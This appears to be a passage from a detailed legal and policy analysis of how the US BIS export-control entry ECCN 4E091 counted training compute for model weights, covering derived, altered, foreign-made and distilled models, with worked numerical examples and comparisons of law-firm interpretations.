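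BIS was partly to blame for the confusion about what the 25 per cent should be taken from, because the entry has two provisions numbered 2. Note 2 excludes closed models weaker than the best open one. Technical Note 2 explains how to count operations and is the only place in the entry where BIS defined "operations". Someone who reads "defined in Note 2" as a reference to Technical Note 2 will naturally take the percentage from the model's own training, as Perkins Coie did. But Technical Note 2 does not specify any particular model's operations, so it provides no number to take 25 per cent of. In the preamble, BIS also used "Note 2 to the ECCN" to mean the exclusion, two sentences after describing the allowance. The 25 per cent is therefore better read as a share of the Note 2 figure.

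The disagreement would have mattered once open models became large. Suppose the most advanced published model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, the best published methods could match it with 2 × 10^26, and a company wants to build on the published model.

| Version of the limit | Fixed amount | Percentage | Allowance in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% of the Note 2 figure | 5 × 10^25 |
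| Preamble | 2 × 10^25 | 25% of the Note 2 figure | 5 × 10^25 |
| ArentFox Schiff | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model | 10^26 |
| Perkins Coie | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% of total training operations | About 1.3 × 10^26 |
| WilmerHale | 10^25 | 10% of training operations | About 4.4 × 10^25 |

The last two rows assume that the firms were counting all the operations used to train the finished model, including those used to train the original model. Under that assumption, a company that followed Perkins Coie could have added more than twice as much training as the regulation permitted.

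### Exceeding the allowance was not enough

An entry on the control list has a heading that describes the controlled item, and notes that take some things out. In ECCN 4E091, BIS wrote that "the list of items controlled is contained in the ECCN heading", and the heading covers only models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A developer that exceeded the Note 1 allowance therefore lost an exemption, which mattered only if the heading covered its model to begin with. A closed model built on published weights needed a licence only if it met all three of these conditions:

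1. Its total operations, including those of the published original, came to at least 10^26.
2. That total was not below the Note 2 figure.
3. The operations added to the published weights exceeded the Note 1 allowance.

For the first condition, BIS counted operations across a model's whole history, with no exception for training done by someone else. If only a developer's own training had counted, the fixed allowance would have had no purpose, because a developer that added 2.5 × 10^25 operations or fewer would always have been below 10^26.

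Perkins Coie wrote that a closed model derived from an open one "is subject to control" if its additional training exceeds the limit, but did not mention the total. A client relying on that sentence would have thought it needed a licence for a version of Llama 3.1 405B trained with 3 × 10^25 additional operations, but the heading does not cover that model because its total is only 6.8 × 10^25. Perkins Coie's reading would also have put a model built partly from public weights under stricter rules than one trained from scratch, in secret, with the same number of operations. WilmerHale correctly presented the allowance as one of several "de-control criteria", although its numbers were wrong.

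The phrase "except where" in Note 1 probably led to this mistake. BIS wrote that the entry does not control derived models except where they exceed the limit, and a quick reader may conclude that it controls every derived model over the limit. In context, the phrase means only that the ordinary tests apply to those models.

The following cases assume the developer keeps the new weights private. If it published them, they would be exempt no matter how much training it had added.

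| Published model | Operations added | Total | Note 2 figure | Note 1 allowance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Not controlled: total is below the heading's threshold |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Below 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Not controlled: within the allowance |
| 9 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Below 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Controlled |
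| 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Not controlled: within the allowance |
| 4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Controlled |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Not controlled: total is below the Note 2 figure |

The second and third rows show how abruptly the treatment changed. A US company that had added 2 × 10^25 operations could have sent its model to a bank headquartered in India without a licence under ECCN 4E091. If it had gone on to 4 × 10^25, it would have needed a licence, and BIS would have presumed denial. A company with such a customer would have had good reason to stop training at 2.5 × 10^25, or to keep an earlier version for export.

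The fourth row depends on the Note 2 figure being as high as the number of operations used for the published model. If better published methods could have matched that model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the allowance would have been 5 × 10^25, and a developer that added 8 × 10^25 would have needed a licence. Methods published later would not have lowered the allowance, because BIS provided that the figure should not fall once set.

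A closed model exempted by Note 1 would still have been subject to the EAR, probably as EAR99, like the closed models exempted by Note 2.

### When the allowance made a difference

Note 1 changed a derived model's status only if the model would otherwise have been controlled. While the fixed amount applies, this limits the provision to fairly large published models. Let B be the operations used for the published model and x the operations added to it. The heading covers the new model only if

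B + x ≥ 10^26

and Note 1 exempts it only if

x ≤ 2.5 × 10^25

Both can be true only if B is at least 10^26 − 2.5 × 10^25, or 7.5 × 10^25. With a smaller published model, a developer that stayed within the allowance could not reach the threshold and needed no exemption. It could even exceed the allowance, as long as the total stayed below 10^26. For Llama 3.1 405B, that left room for 6.2 × 10^25 operations of further training, about two and a half times the allowance.

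How much further training a developer could do before the model became controlled therefore depended on how much compute had been used to train the published model. The limit was close to 10^26 operations for a published model trained with very little compute. It fell steadily as that compute increased, reaching 2.5 × 10^25 for a published model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and stayed at that level for models trained with more. Once the Note 2 figure rose above 10^26, the same reasoning would have applied with that figure in place of the 10^26 threshold. Note 1 would then have mattered only for published models trained with at least three-quarters of the Note 2 figure.

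Perkins Coie estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly double the number used to train the most advanced models when the rule came out. On that estimate, no published model had reached 7.5 × 10^25 operations, so the allowance did not change any model's status. BIS had written it for larger open models it expected in the future.

### Several rounds of training

Companies often improve a model in stages, and one may build on another's work. Suppose a company takes a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it with 1.5 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, but the company is within the allowance, so it can keep the new model private and export it. It then sells a copy to a second American company, which adds another 1.5 × 10^25 operations of training.

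The second company's model is controlled, even though the company used only 1.5 × 10^25 operations and started from an uncontrolled model. Note 1 measures additional training from published weights, so unpublished rounds of training add up even when different companies carry them out. The first company never published its version, so the count starts from the original model. Since then, the two companies have added 3 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26 and puts the new model over the allowance.

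A stricter reading would look only at the immediate parent. The second company's model would then not be derived from published weights, and Note 1 would not apply however little training the company had added. The two readings give the same answer in this example but differ if the second company adds only 5 × 10^24 operations. The total added since publication is then 2 × 10^25, which is within the allowance. Counting from the last published ancestor fits the purpose of the provision better, because BIS had no obvious reason to treat this model differently from one to which a single company had added the same amount of training.

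On either reading, the second company has to know how much training the first one did. Note 1 does not require a seller to disclose this, so a careful buyer would have asked for it in the contract.

Once an intermediate model was published, the count of training operations started again from zero. If the first company had published its version, trained with 1.05 × 10^26 operations, the second would have added only 1.5 × 10^25 operations to published weights. The second company's model would then have been exempt, even though its weights and its total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have been the same as before.

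The rule did not limit how often a developer could do this. Starting from a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, a developer could add 2.5 × 10^25 operations four times, publishing the result each time, and have a published model of 1.9 × 10^26 operations. A fifth round would have produced a private model of 2.15 × 10^26 operations that needed no licence under ECCN 4E091. If the developer had not published the intermediate models, its model would have become controlled in the second round.

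This result follows from BIS's reasons for exempting published weights, though it looks like a loophole. Someone who stole the private model would have gained only the last round of training, because everything before it could already be downloaded. The developer also gave up some of its advantage by publishing, since its competitors could download each published version.

The order of publication and training seems not to have mattered. Note 1 applies to a model derived from one whose weights "have been" published, and BIS did not require publication to come before the further training. Suppose a laboratory had privately trained a model with 2.2 × 10^26 operations and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, after 2 × 10^26. The finished model would have been controlled. If the laboratory then published the checkpoint, the finished model would arguably have counted as derived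 from published weights with 2 × 10^25 additional operations, and the control would have ended.

The operations used for separate versions of the same published model were not added together in this way. A company could have made ten private models from one published original, using 2 × 10^25 additional operations for each, and all ten would have been within the allowance.

### What the allowance would have cost to use up

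The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in a public comment to BIS on the framework that controls on model weights burden small teams. One test of this claim is how much a team would have had to spend on training to exceed the fixed allowance.

1. Perkins Coie equated a total processing performance of 790 million with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, which gives about 15,800 per chip. BIS's score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. In sixteen-bit arithmetic, such a chip therefore performs about 990 trillion operations a second, or roughly 10^15.
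2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Assuming that they achieve 40 per cent of full speed in training, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
3. At that rate, 2.5 × 10^25 operations take 6.25 × 10^10 seconds on one chip, or about 17.4 million chip-hours.
4. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the cost is about $35 million.

The cost depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to about $21 million at 50 per cent of full speed and $1.50 an hour, and rises to about $69 million at 30 per cent and $3. Eight-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these amounts, because it runs about twice as fast but BIS counted it at the same rate. But the amounts leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

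A team with 100 such chips would have needed about 20 years to use up the allowance, and one with 1,000 chips about two years. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. For example, training Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, one ten-thousandth of the allowance, and costs about $3,400 on the same assumptions. Even a team that followed WilmerHale's mistaken limit of 10^25 operations would have had to spend about $14 million to reach it.

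The objection is weak for teams that build on published models, because almost none of them would have come near the limit, and they could have known this without a lawyer or an exact count. Note 1 would not have helped a start-up headquartered in Poland or India obtain the weights of a controlled closed model, but developers rarely share such weights with anyone.

Based on the cost estimate, a foreign military that obtained a private model left unprotected at the limit of the allowance would have saved about $35 million in computation, plus whatever the developer had spent on data and expertise. That saving would matter little to a large state with plenty of advanced chips, but a good deal to a terrorist group or a country that could not buy such chips.

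BIS set the floor as a number of operations, so the cost of reaching it would have fallen as chips improved. If the price of an operation halved every two years, training that cost $35 million would cost about $9 million four years later. Smaller companies would gradually have been able to afford enough training to reach the limit, which would have risen only if better open models had pushed the Note 2 figure above 10^26.

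## Did an altered copy of a controlled model stay controlled?

The Note 1 allowance helped only developers who built on published weights. BIS wrote no equivalent for closed models, so a developer that altered a controlled one had to apply the threshold of 10^26 operations in the heading of ECCN 4E091. That threshold is based on the operations used to train the model, and later changes cannot reduce that total. A lightly altered copy therefore stayed controlled, though BIS did not address some kinds of alteration.

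Suppose a US laboratory has a closed model with a trillion weights, which it trained on about 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (3.33 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^26 operations

The Note 2 figure is below 10^26, so the model is controlled. At two bytes each, its weights take up two terabytes. The laboratory then prepares five altered versions for a customer abroad.

| Change | What the laboratory sends | Operations in its history | Position under ECCN 4E091 |
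|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 2 terabytes | 2.00006 × 10^26 | Controlled |
| Quantization to four bits | 500 gigabytes | 2 × 10^26 | Almost certainly controlled |
| Pruning 60 per cent of the weights | 800 gigabytes | 2 × 10^26, plus any retraining | Very probably controlled |
| Merging with a published model | 2 terabytes | At least 2 × 10^26 | Probably controlled |
| Training an adapter and sending it alone | About 4 gigabytes | Open to dispute | Unclear |

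### Fine-tuning and quantization

Fine-tuning is the easy case because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted it as training. In this example, it adds 6 × 10^21 operations, which raises the total by 0.003 per cent.

The purpose of the fine-tuning made no difference, because BIS counted training operations and did not test a model's abilities. If the laboratory trained the model to forget what it had learned about pathogens, the laboratory would still need a licence, even though the model would be much less useful to a weapons programme. Fine-tuning could also bring an exempt model under control. If the Note 2 figure were 2.05 × 10^26 operations, the original model would be exempt, but a version trained for another 10^25 operations would not.

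The case that a quantized copy stayed controlled takes slightly more argument. A common quantization method divides the weights into small groups, sets 16 evenly spaced levels across each group's range, and stores each weight as the four-bit number of the nearest level. BIS defined parameters as values "learned during training". Each quantized weight approximates a learned value, and the model has the same training history as before. An exporter could argue that a rounding program, not training, produced the new numbers, but on that reading a laboratory could remove any model from the controls by changing the last digit of every weight.

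BIS mentioned quantization only in a note to section 734.9(l), the rule on weights made abroad, and not in the control entry itself. The note explains which foreign items count as "specified in ECCN 4E091", so it shows how BIS understood the entry. Lawyers sometimes infer from such a difference that an omission was deliberate, but the note makes that inference weak here. It would also be odd to control a quantized copy made abroad but not an identical one made in the United States.

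### Pruning and merging

Pruning deletes weights that contribute little to the output, either one at a time or in whole blocks. Developers usually retrain the smaller model for a while to recover lost accuracy. BIS did not mention pruning in the entry, but it counted the operations a developer had actually used, not the number needed to train the smaller model from scratch. It is therefore fairly clear that the operations used to train the deleted weights still counted. A laboratory that had deleted 60 per cent of its weights would be wrong to put only the remaining 400 billion into the formula 6ND, which would give 8 × 10^25, below the threshold.

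It is less clear how much of the original model has to survive, because BIS set no minimum share. Suppose another developer takes only the table that turns tokens into numbers, perhaps 1 per cent of the weights, and trains a new model around it with 10^25 operations. If the operations used to train the original model count, the new model's total is 2.1 × 10^26 and it is controlled; otherwise the total is 10^25. Since parameters include "any value" learned in training, on a literal reading the laboratory would have needed a licence to send even the table by itself, although nobody could run it as a model.

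Merging combines the weights of two models with the same structure, most simply by averaging each pair of corresponding weights. It needs little or no further training, but it usually works well only if both models were derived from the same original model. If the laboratory merges two fine-tuned versions of its own model, the result is clearly controlled, since both versions were built on the same 2 × 10^26 operations of training.

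A merge of a closed model with a published one is harder to classify. The better reading of Note 1 is that the closed model's 2 × 10^26 operations count as additional training that went into the merged model, which puts it far over the allowance. Otherwise a laboratory could remove a closed model from control by mixing in a tiny share of a compatible published one. The wording of Note 1 still leaves some room to argue that the merged model is exempt because it derives from published weights and averaging added no training.

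Merging could also produce a controlled model from two uncontrolled ones. Suppose two companies start from the same closed model, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, and each adds 5 × 10^25 of its own. Each version has a total of 7 × 10^25 and is below the threshold. If the companies merge their versions, the combined history is:

(2 × 10^25) + (5 × 10^25) + (5 × 10^25) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This counts the shared training once. BIS did not say whether to add the two branches together, but adding them seems right because both contributed to the merged weights. The companies would then have needed a licence to export the merged model, even though merging took almost no computation and they could freely export the two models it was made from.

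### Sending an adapter by itself

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Many of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number such as 16. The adapted model then uses

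W + BA

in place of W. If W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it holds about 268 million weights, while B and A together hold about 524,000, or 0.2 per cent as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole trillion-weight model would have about 2 billion weights.

If the laboratory adds BA to W and sends the result, it has sent an ordinary fine-tuned model, which is controlled. It is uncertain whether B and A are controlled on their own. The argument for control is that they are learned values and literally parameters "for" a model with more than 2 × 10^26 operations in its history. Every step of their training also ran data through the whole original model.

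On the second reading, the adapter is not controlled because an adapter is not a model. Training this one on a billion tokens takes only about 4 × 10^21 operations, at roughly four operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six, because the developer does not compute updates to the fixed weights. More importantly, a recipient without the original model cannot use the adapter, so sending it does not create the danger that BIS gave as its reason for controlling weights. This reading fits the purpose of the control better, but the first is closer to its wording, and a cautious exporter would have asked BIS for a classification.

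The uncertainty would seldom have mattered to a customer that lawfully held the original model. A customer that had received the model under License Exception AIA could have received the adapter under the same exception and conditions.

Foreign customers could also have had a model fine-tuned without receiving any weights. BIS's security guidelines for validated end users, which AGORA reproduces, gave fine-tuning as an example of what a secure API might offer. The customer would upload training examples, and the developer would train an adapter and keep it on its own servers. The adapter's classification would matter only if the customer wanted to take a copy.

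### Models trained abroad on US-controlled chips

The EAR apply to US-origin items wherever they are, but a model a Swiss company trains in Zurich is not of US origin. BIS claimed jurisdiction over such models through a foreign direct product rule, which covers items made abroad with specified US-controlled technology or equipment. BIS argued that weights produced abroad with US technology posed the same risk as weights produced in the United States. It had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology, and believed that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips.

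Under section 734.9(l), foreign-made weights are subject to the EAR if they meet four conditions.

1. They fall under ECCN 4E091. Published models and models below the threshold are therefore outside the rule.
2. A complete plant, or a "major component" of one, produced them outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to producing an item. This is the language of factories, but BIS explained in the preamble to the framework that chips and servers count.
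3. That plant or component is itself subject to the EAR and appears in one of nine control entries. The main ones are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. The other seven cover related products, such as servers and security equipment, that BIS lists elsewhere because of their other functions.
4. Their destination is anywhere in the world.

Weights that meet these conditions are subject to the same licence requirement and exception as American weights. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, likewise describes chips and servers as major components.

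The third condition covered more than American chips. BIS named all of entry 3A090, including a class of slower chips that exporters could send to most countries without a licence. A chip made in Taiwan is also subject to the EAR if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. Before January 2025 that provision applied mainly to chips bound for particular groups of countries, including China, but the framework extended it to chips going anywhere. Under the two provisions, US technology brought the Taiwanese chip under US jurisdiction, and use of that chip brought the Swiss model under it too.

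In the note to section 734.9(l), BIS wrote that the foreign items covered include any that someone has "further trained or modified via post-training techniques", such as fine-tuning and quantization. Suppose the Swiss company trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on US-controlled chips, then fine-tunes it with another 10^24 operations on hardware that appears in none of the nine entries. The fine-tuned model would still be subject to the EAR, because BIS wrote in the preamble that using unlisted hardware for further training would not change a model's status.

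The fine-tuned model, with a total of 2.01 × 10^26 operations, therefore stays covered. The Swiss company would need a licence to send it to a bank in India. It would need one even to move the weights to its own data centre in Germany, and BIS would presume denial because Switzerland was not a listed country.

Law firms differed on the reverse case, in which a company trains a model on unlisted hardware and later alters it on US-controlled chips. WilmerHale told clients that the rule covers any foreign weights that a developer trains, fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise modifies on the specified equipment. ArentFox Schiff read the note more narrowly, to mean that further training does not change the status of a foreign-produced model, so one that began outside US jurisdiction would remain outside it.

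WilmerHale's reading is closer to the legal text. Fine-tuned weights are a new set of numbers, and in this case US-controlled chips produced them. BIS set no minimum share of the work that such chips had to do, so a company could train a model entirely on unlisted hardware and then quantize it on a single US-controlled server, which would put the quantized copy under US jurisdiction but not the original. BIS may not have considered this result, since it thought that training on this scale required advanced chips.

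### US weights inside a foreign model

Section 734.9(l) does not clearly cover US weights that someone alters abroad on equipment outside the nine entries. Suppose the US laboratory lawfully sends its model to a French company, which fine-tunes it in Paris on such equipment. The original training took place in the United States, and the fine-tuning used no US-controlled equipment, so jurisdiction depends on the American content of the French model.

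The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Interpretations related to exports of technology and software* provides that US-origin technology "does not lose its U.S.-origin" when someone uses it abroad or mixes it with other technology. The mixture is subject to the Export Administration Regulations like the original, unless the de minimis rule excludes it. BIS classed model weights as technology, but the provision fits them imperfectly because BIS wrote it with technical data for plants and equipment in mind.

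The de minimis rule excludes foreign technology if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value. The limit is 10 per cent for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran and North Korea. BIS allows no de minimis level for some items, such as certain encryption technology, but it did not add ECCN 4E091 to that list. The French company could therefore, in principle, have used the exclusion.

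1. Value the US weights at their fair market price in France. If there is no such price, use another reliable method, such as comparable prices or the cost of production.
2. Value the finished model at its fair market price where the company sells it.
3. Divide the first value by the second.
4. Send BIS a one-time report explaining the calculation and wait 30 days. If BIS does not respond in that time, the company may rely on the result unless BIS later tells it otherwise.

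At the price assumed earlier, $35 million for 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the computation for the US model would have cost about $280 million. If the company used that figure as the value of the weights, its finished model would have to be worth at least $1.12 billion to qualify for most destinations, and $2.8 billion for Iran. A much larger French model that used the US weights as one component might qualify, but a fine-tuned, quantized or pruned copy almost never would, because nearly all its value comes from the original.

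The test is a poor fit for model weights because developers rarely sell them. It also relies on monetary value, although ECCN 4E091 controls weights based on the number of operations used in training. Two companies could add the same training to the same US model and get different results because one had paid less for it.

A model that passed the de minimis test could still have been subject to the EAR, because the foreign direct product rule is a separate ground for jurisdiction. On WilmerHale's reading, if the French company had used US-controlled chips in Paris, its model would have been subject to the EAR under section 734.9(l), however small the value of the US content.

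### The fine-tuning limit for validated end users

BIS set a separate limit on where some companies could fine-tune controlled models. Paragraph 7 of the guidelines in supplement 10 to part 748 of the EAR required validated end users to get BIS's permission to train a controlled model outside the listed countries, or to rent out computing power for such training to companies with headquarters outside them. But they could fine-tune a controlled model without permission if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original.

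For the laboratory's model, the limit is:

0.25 × (2 × 10^26) = 5 × 10^25 operations

Under the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, that much fine-tuning would take 10,000 chips nearly five months and cost about $70 million. So an American cloud company with a validated data centre in India could have done substantial work there to adapt the model to Indian languages.

This permission covered where a model could be trained, not whether the result was controlled. A model fine-tuned up to the limit would have used 2.5 × 10^26 operations in total and would still be controlled. The cloud company would need a licence to give the weights to an Indian customer and would have to store them under the conditions for controlled weights. By contrast, a model developed within the Note 1 allowance fell outside ECCN 4E091. Both provisions use a 25 per cent figure, but they apply it to different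 quantities.

| | Note 1 to ECCN 4E091 | Paragraph 7 of the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Published | Closed and controlled |
| Who could use it | Anyone | Validated end users |
| Basis of the 25 per cent | Note 2 figure, with a minimum allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 operations | Operations used to train the original model |
| Limit for a starting model of 2 × 10^26, if the Note 2 figure is below 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
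| Result within the limit | Not controlled | Controlled |
| Result above the limit | Controlled, if the ordinary tests are met | Controlled, and the training needs BIS's permission |

BIS did not say whether operators could use the permission repeatedly. A model fine-tuned to 2.5 × 10^26 operations is itself a model under ECCN 4E091. If it could serve as a new starting point, the limit for the next round would be a quarter of its total, or 6.25 × 10^25, and the limit would grow with every round. But the word "original" in paragraph 7 suggests that all the rounds together had to stay within 5 × 10^25.

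The permission also did not clearly extend to models just below the threshold. Suppose an operator in India had wanted to add 2 × 10^25 operations to a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25. The total would have been 1.1 × 10^26, so the operator would have been carrying out part of the training of a controlled model, which paragraph 7 prohibited. The exception for fine-tuning covered only models already under ECCN 4E091, and this one was not. On a literal reading, the operator would have needed BIS's permission, though it could have added more than twice as much training to the laboratory's larger model without it.

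## How did the rule count a model trained on another model's outputs?

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Unlike a fine-tuned, quantized or merged copy, the student may contain none of the teacher's weights. If the rule had counted only the student's own training, a laboratory could have trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, kept it in the country, and freely exported a smaller model trained on its outputs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in Technical Note 3 to ECCN 4E091, which adds some or all of the teacher's operations to the student's count. The preamble does not discuss the note, and the note's four sentences do not settle several cases.

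### The steps of the test

BIS called the teacher a "data-generation model". A developer with one teacher had to work through four steps.

1. Find the share of the student's training operations that involved data from the teacher. If it is 10 per cent or less, add nothing.
2. Check whether the data were published, in the sense of section 734.7(a). If they were, add nothing.
3. If the share is above 10 per cent and the data are private, add the operations the teacher used to generate the data.
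4. If the teacher's weights are private too, also add the operations used to train the teacher.

For a language model, the first step is to count tokens. In the formula 6ND, N is the same for every token the student trains on, so the share of operations equals the share of tokens. A token used five times in training counts five times. The share must be calculated from the student's own training operations, before any others are added. Otherwise, adding a large teacher's operations would push the share back below 10 per cent and remove the reason for adding them.

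The exemptions for published data and published teachers follow the reasoning behind the rest of the entry. If the data are public, anyone can train a similar student. If only the teacher's weights are public, anyone can generate similar data, but they have to pay for the computation, which BIS still counted.

BIS treated a model's checkpoints and fine-tuned variants as a single model, so developers could not get below 10 per cent by using several versions of one teacher. If 8 per cent of a student's training was on data from a teacher and 7 per cent was on data from a fine-tuned version of that teacher, the two counted together as 15 per cent.

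BIS did not define "generated". Text that a teacher model produces clearly counts, and so, presumably, do the lists of probabilities that some developers train a student to imitate instead of finished text. Using a large model to pick out the best web pages is only curation, which Technical Note 2 excludes from the count. Using a teacher to grade a student's answers falls somewhere between generation and curation.

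### A worked example

Suppose a US laboratory has a closed teacher with 500 billion weights, which it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The teacher writes a trillion tokens of text, at about two operations per weight for each token:

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 operations

The laboratory then trains a student with 200 billion weights on 25 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations

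The student reads the teacher's text five times, so the text supplies 5 trillion of the 25 trillion tokens, or 20 per cent. The laboratory keeps the text and the teacher's weights private, and the student's count is therefore:

(3 × 10^25) + 10^24 + (2 × 10^26) = 2.31 × 10^26 operations

If the Note 2 figure is below 10^26, the student is controlled, even though its own training used less than a third of the threshold. Small changes to the facts give very different results.

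| Change to the example | What the laboratory adds | Student's count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generation and the teacher's training | 2.31 × 10^26 | Controlled |
| The teacher's data make up 9 per cent | Nothing | 3 × 10^25 | Not controlled |
| The teacher's weights are published | Generation only | 3.1 × 10^25 | Not controlled |
| The data set is published | Nothing | 3 × 10^25 | Not controlled |
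| Two closed teachers supply 8 per cent each | Open to dispute | 3 × 10^25 or about 2.3 × 10^26 | Unclear |

In the fourth row, the laboratory can keep the teacher model secret. It has to publish only the trillion tokens of text, though its competitors could then train on them too.

Because of the jump at 10 per cent, longer training can also free a model from the control. The student in the example spends 6 × 10^24 operations on the teacher's text. If the laboratory kept training it on ordinary web pages until its own total reached 6 × 10^25, the share would fall to exactly 10 per cent. The count would drop from 2.31 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^25, and the control would no longer apply. The student would have kept the same training on the teacher's text and had twice as much training overall, so it would probably be stronger than before.

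BIS could have avoided the jump by adding the teacher's training compute in proportion to the share of the student's data that the teacher generated. In the example, this would add 20 per cent of 2 × 10^26, or 4 × 10^25, for a total of 7.1 × 10^25. But how much a student learns is not proportional to the amount of data either, since a small set of excellent examples can teach it a great deal.

### More than one teacher

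If several closed models generated the data, a developer counts the training operations of only the teacher that used the most. Suppose two closed teachers, trained with 6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations, each supply 20 per cent of the data for a student trained with 3 × 10^25. The student's count is 9 × 10^25 plus the operations used to generate the data, which would probably leave it just below the threshold. Counting both teachers would have raised the 9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26.

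It is unclear whether this provision also combines teachers that individually fall below 10 per cent. It applied where "multiple models" with private weights had produced the data behind more than 10 per cent of the student's training operations. Taken alone, that condition most naturally describes a combined share. On that reading, the laboratory in the last row of the table would have to add the larger teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations, because the two teachers together supply 16 per cent. This reading also closes a loophole, since otherwise a student could get 90 per cent of its training from ten closed models, at 9 per cent each, without adding any of their operations.

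The rest of the note suggests that the provision on several teachers only limits what a developer adds once individual teachers have passed 10 per cent. The opening sentence requires data from "a single data-generation model", and the sentence on variants would be largely unnecessary if BIS always combined the shares of closed models. The provision also omits the condition that the data be private. If it applied by itself, a developer would have to add a teacher's training because of text on a public website when there were two teachers, but not when there was only one. These are good arguments for the narrower reading, but the first reading is plausible enough that a careful exporter would have asked BIS before relying on a count of 3 × 10^25.

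### Chains of teachers and self-generated data

BIS provided that no training operation should count more than once. In its example, model A generates data for models B and C, which then generate data for model D. D's count includes the operations used to train A, even though A did not generate data for D directly, but it includes them only once.

Suppose that all four models are closed, each relies on its teachers for more than 10 per cent of its training, and their own training took these amounts:

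- A: 5 × 10^25 operations
- B: 3 × 10^25
- C: 2 × 10^25
- D: 10^25

Excluding the compute used to generate data, B's count is 8 × 10^25 and C's is 7 × 10^25. If D inherited both counts in full, A's training would be counted twice and D's total would be 1.6 × 10^26. Counting A once reduces the total to 1.1 × 10^26, still above the threshold. But under the provision on models with several teachers, D inherits only from B, the teacher with the higher count, so its total is 9 × 10^25, below the threshold. That total seems right, although it makes the example odd, because A could then enter D's count only once anyway.

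Publishing the weights of a model in the middle of a chain removes its training from the count for later models. For example, if B were D's only teacher and B's developer had published its weights, the operations used to train B would not count toward D's total, and presumably A's would not either.

The bar on double counting matters more when a model is trained on its own outputs, which is now a common way to improve reasoning. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, uses it to generate solutions to mathematical problems, and then trains it on the correct ones with another 10^25. Training on these solutions, which an earlier checkpoint of the same model generated, accounts for 14 per cent of the training operations. Without the bar, the laboratory would count the first 6 × 10^25 operations twice and reach 1.3 × 10^26. With it, the total is 7 × 10^25 plus the operations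 used to generate the solutions.

Counting the operations used to generate training data could sometimes determine whether a model was controlled. Suppose a model has 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 1.2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning on its own answers, which is 13 per cent of the training total. If the laboratory generates many answers and discards three in five, generating them takes about 10^25 operations. Training alone comes to 9.2 × 10^25 operations, but adding generation brings the count to 1.02 × 10^26, which is above the rule's 10^26 threshold, so the model is controlled.

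Technical Note 3 partly answers how to count reinforcement learning. If a model's private answers make up more than 10 per cent of its training, the operations used to generate them count. Below that level they probably don't, because BIS would hardly have needed a threshold for operations that always counted. However, the phrase "all steps" in Technical Note 2 supports counting them even below the threshold.

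### The 10 per cent gap

The main weakness of the note is that developers usually distil a model after pre-training, when most of the training operations have already been done. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. A student that learned from its teacher only at this stage would inherit nothing under the note, however powerful the teacher was. The student in the worked example could train on 2.5 trillion tokens of its teacher's text before reaching the limit.

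In a paper finished just before BIS issued the rule, Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could train an "incognito" model above a compute threshold, never release it, and use it to teach a marketable model that stays below the threshold. They proposed regulating every student whose teacher was above the threshold. This would prevent the evasion, but it would also cover a model that had learned from only a handful of a large model's answers. Some minimum share is therefore sensible, but 10 per cent of all operations is far above the level at which distillation normally takes place.

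Few lawyers or researchers seem to have written about the note. ArentFox Schiff covered published models and Note 2 when explaining which models were excluded, while Perkins Coie described the new entry by its threshold of 10^26 operations. The closest work on compute governance is *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), which cites the BIS rule as one of several that rely on thresholds. Although the rule's Technical Notes 2 and 3 amounted to public guidelines for counting compute, Casper et al. write that they know of only two such sets, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and one from the European Commission.

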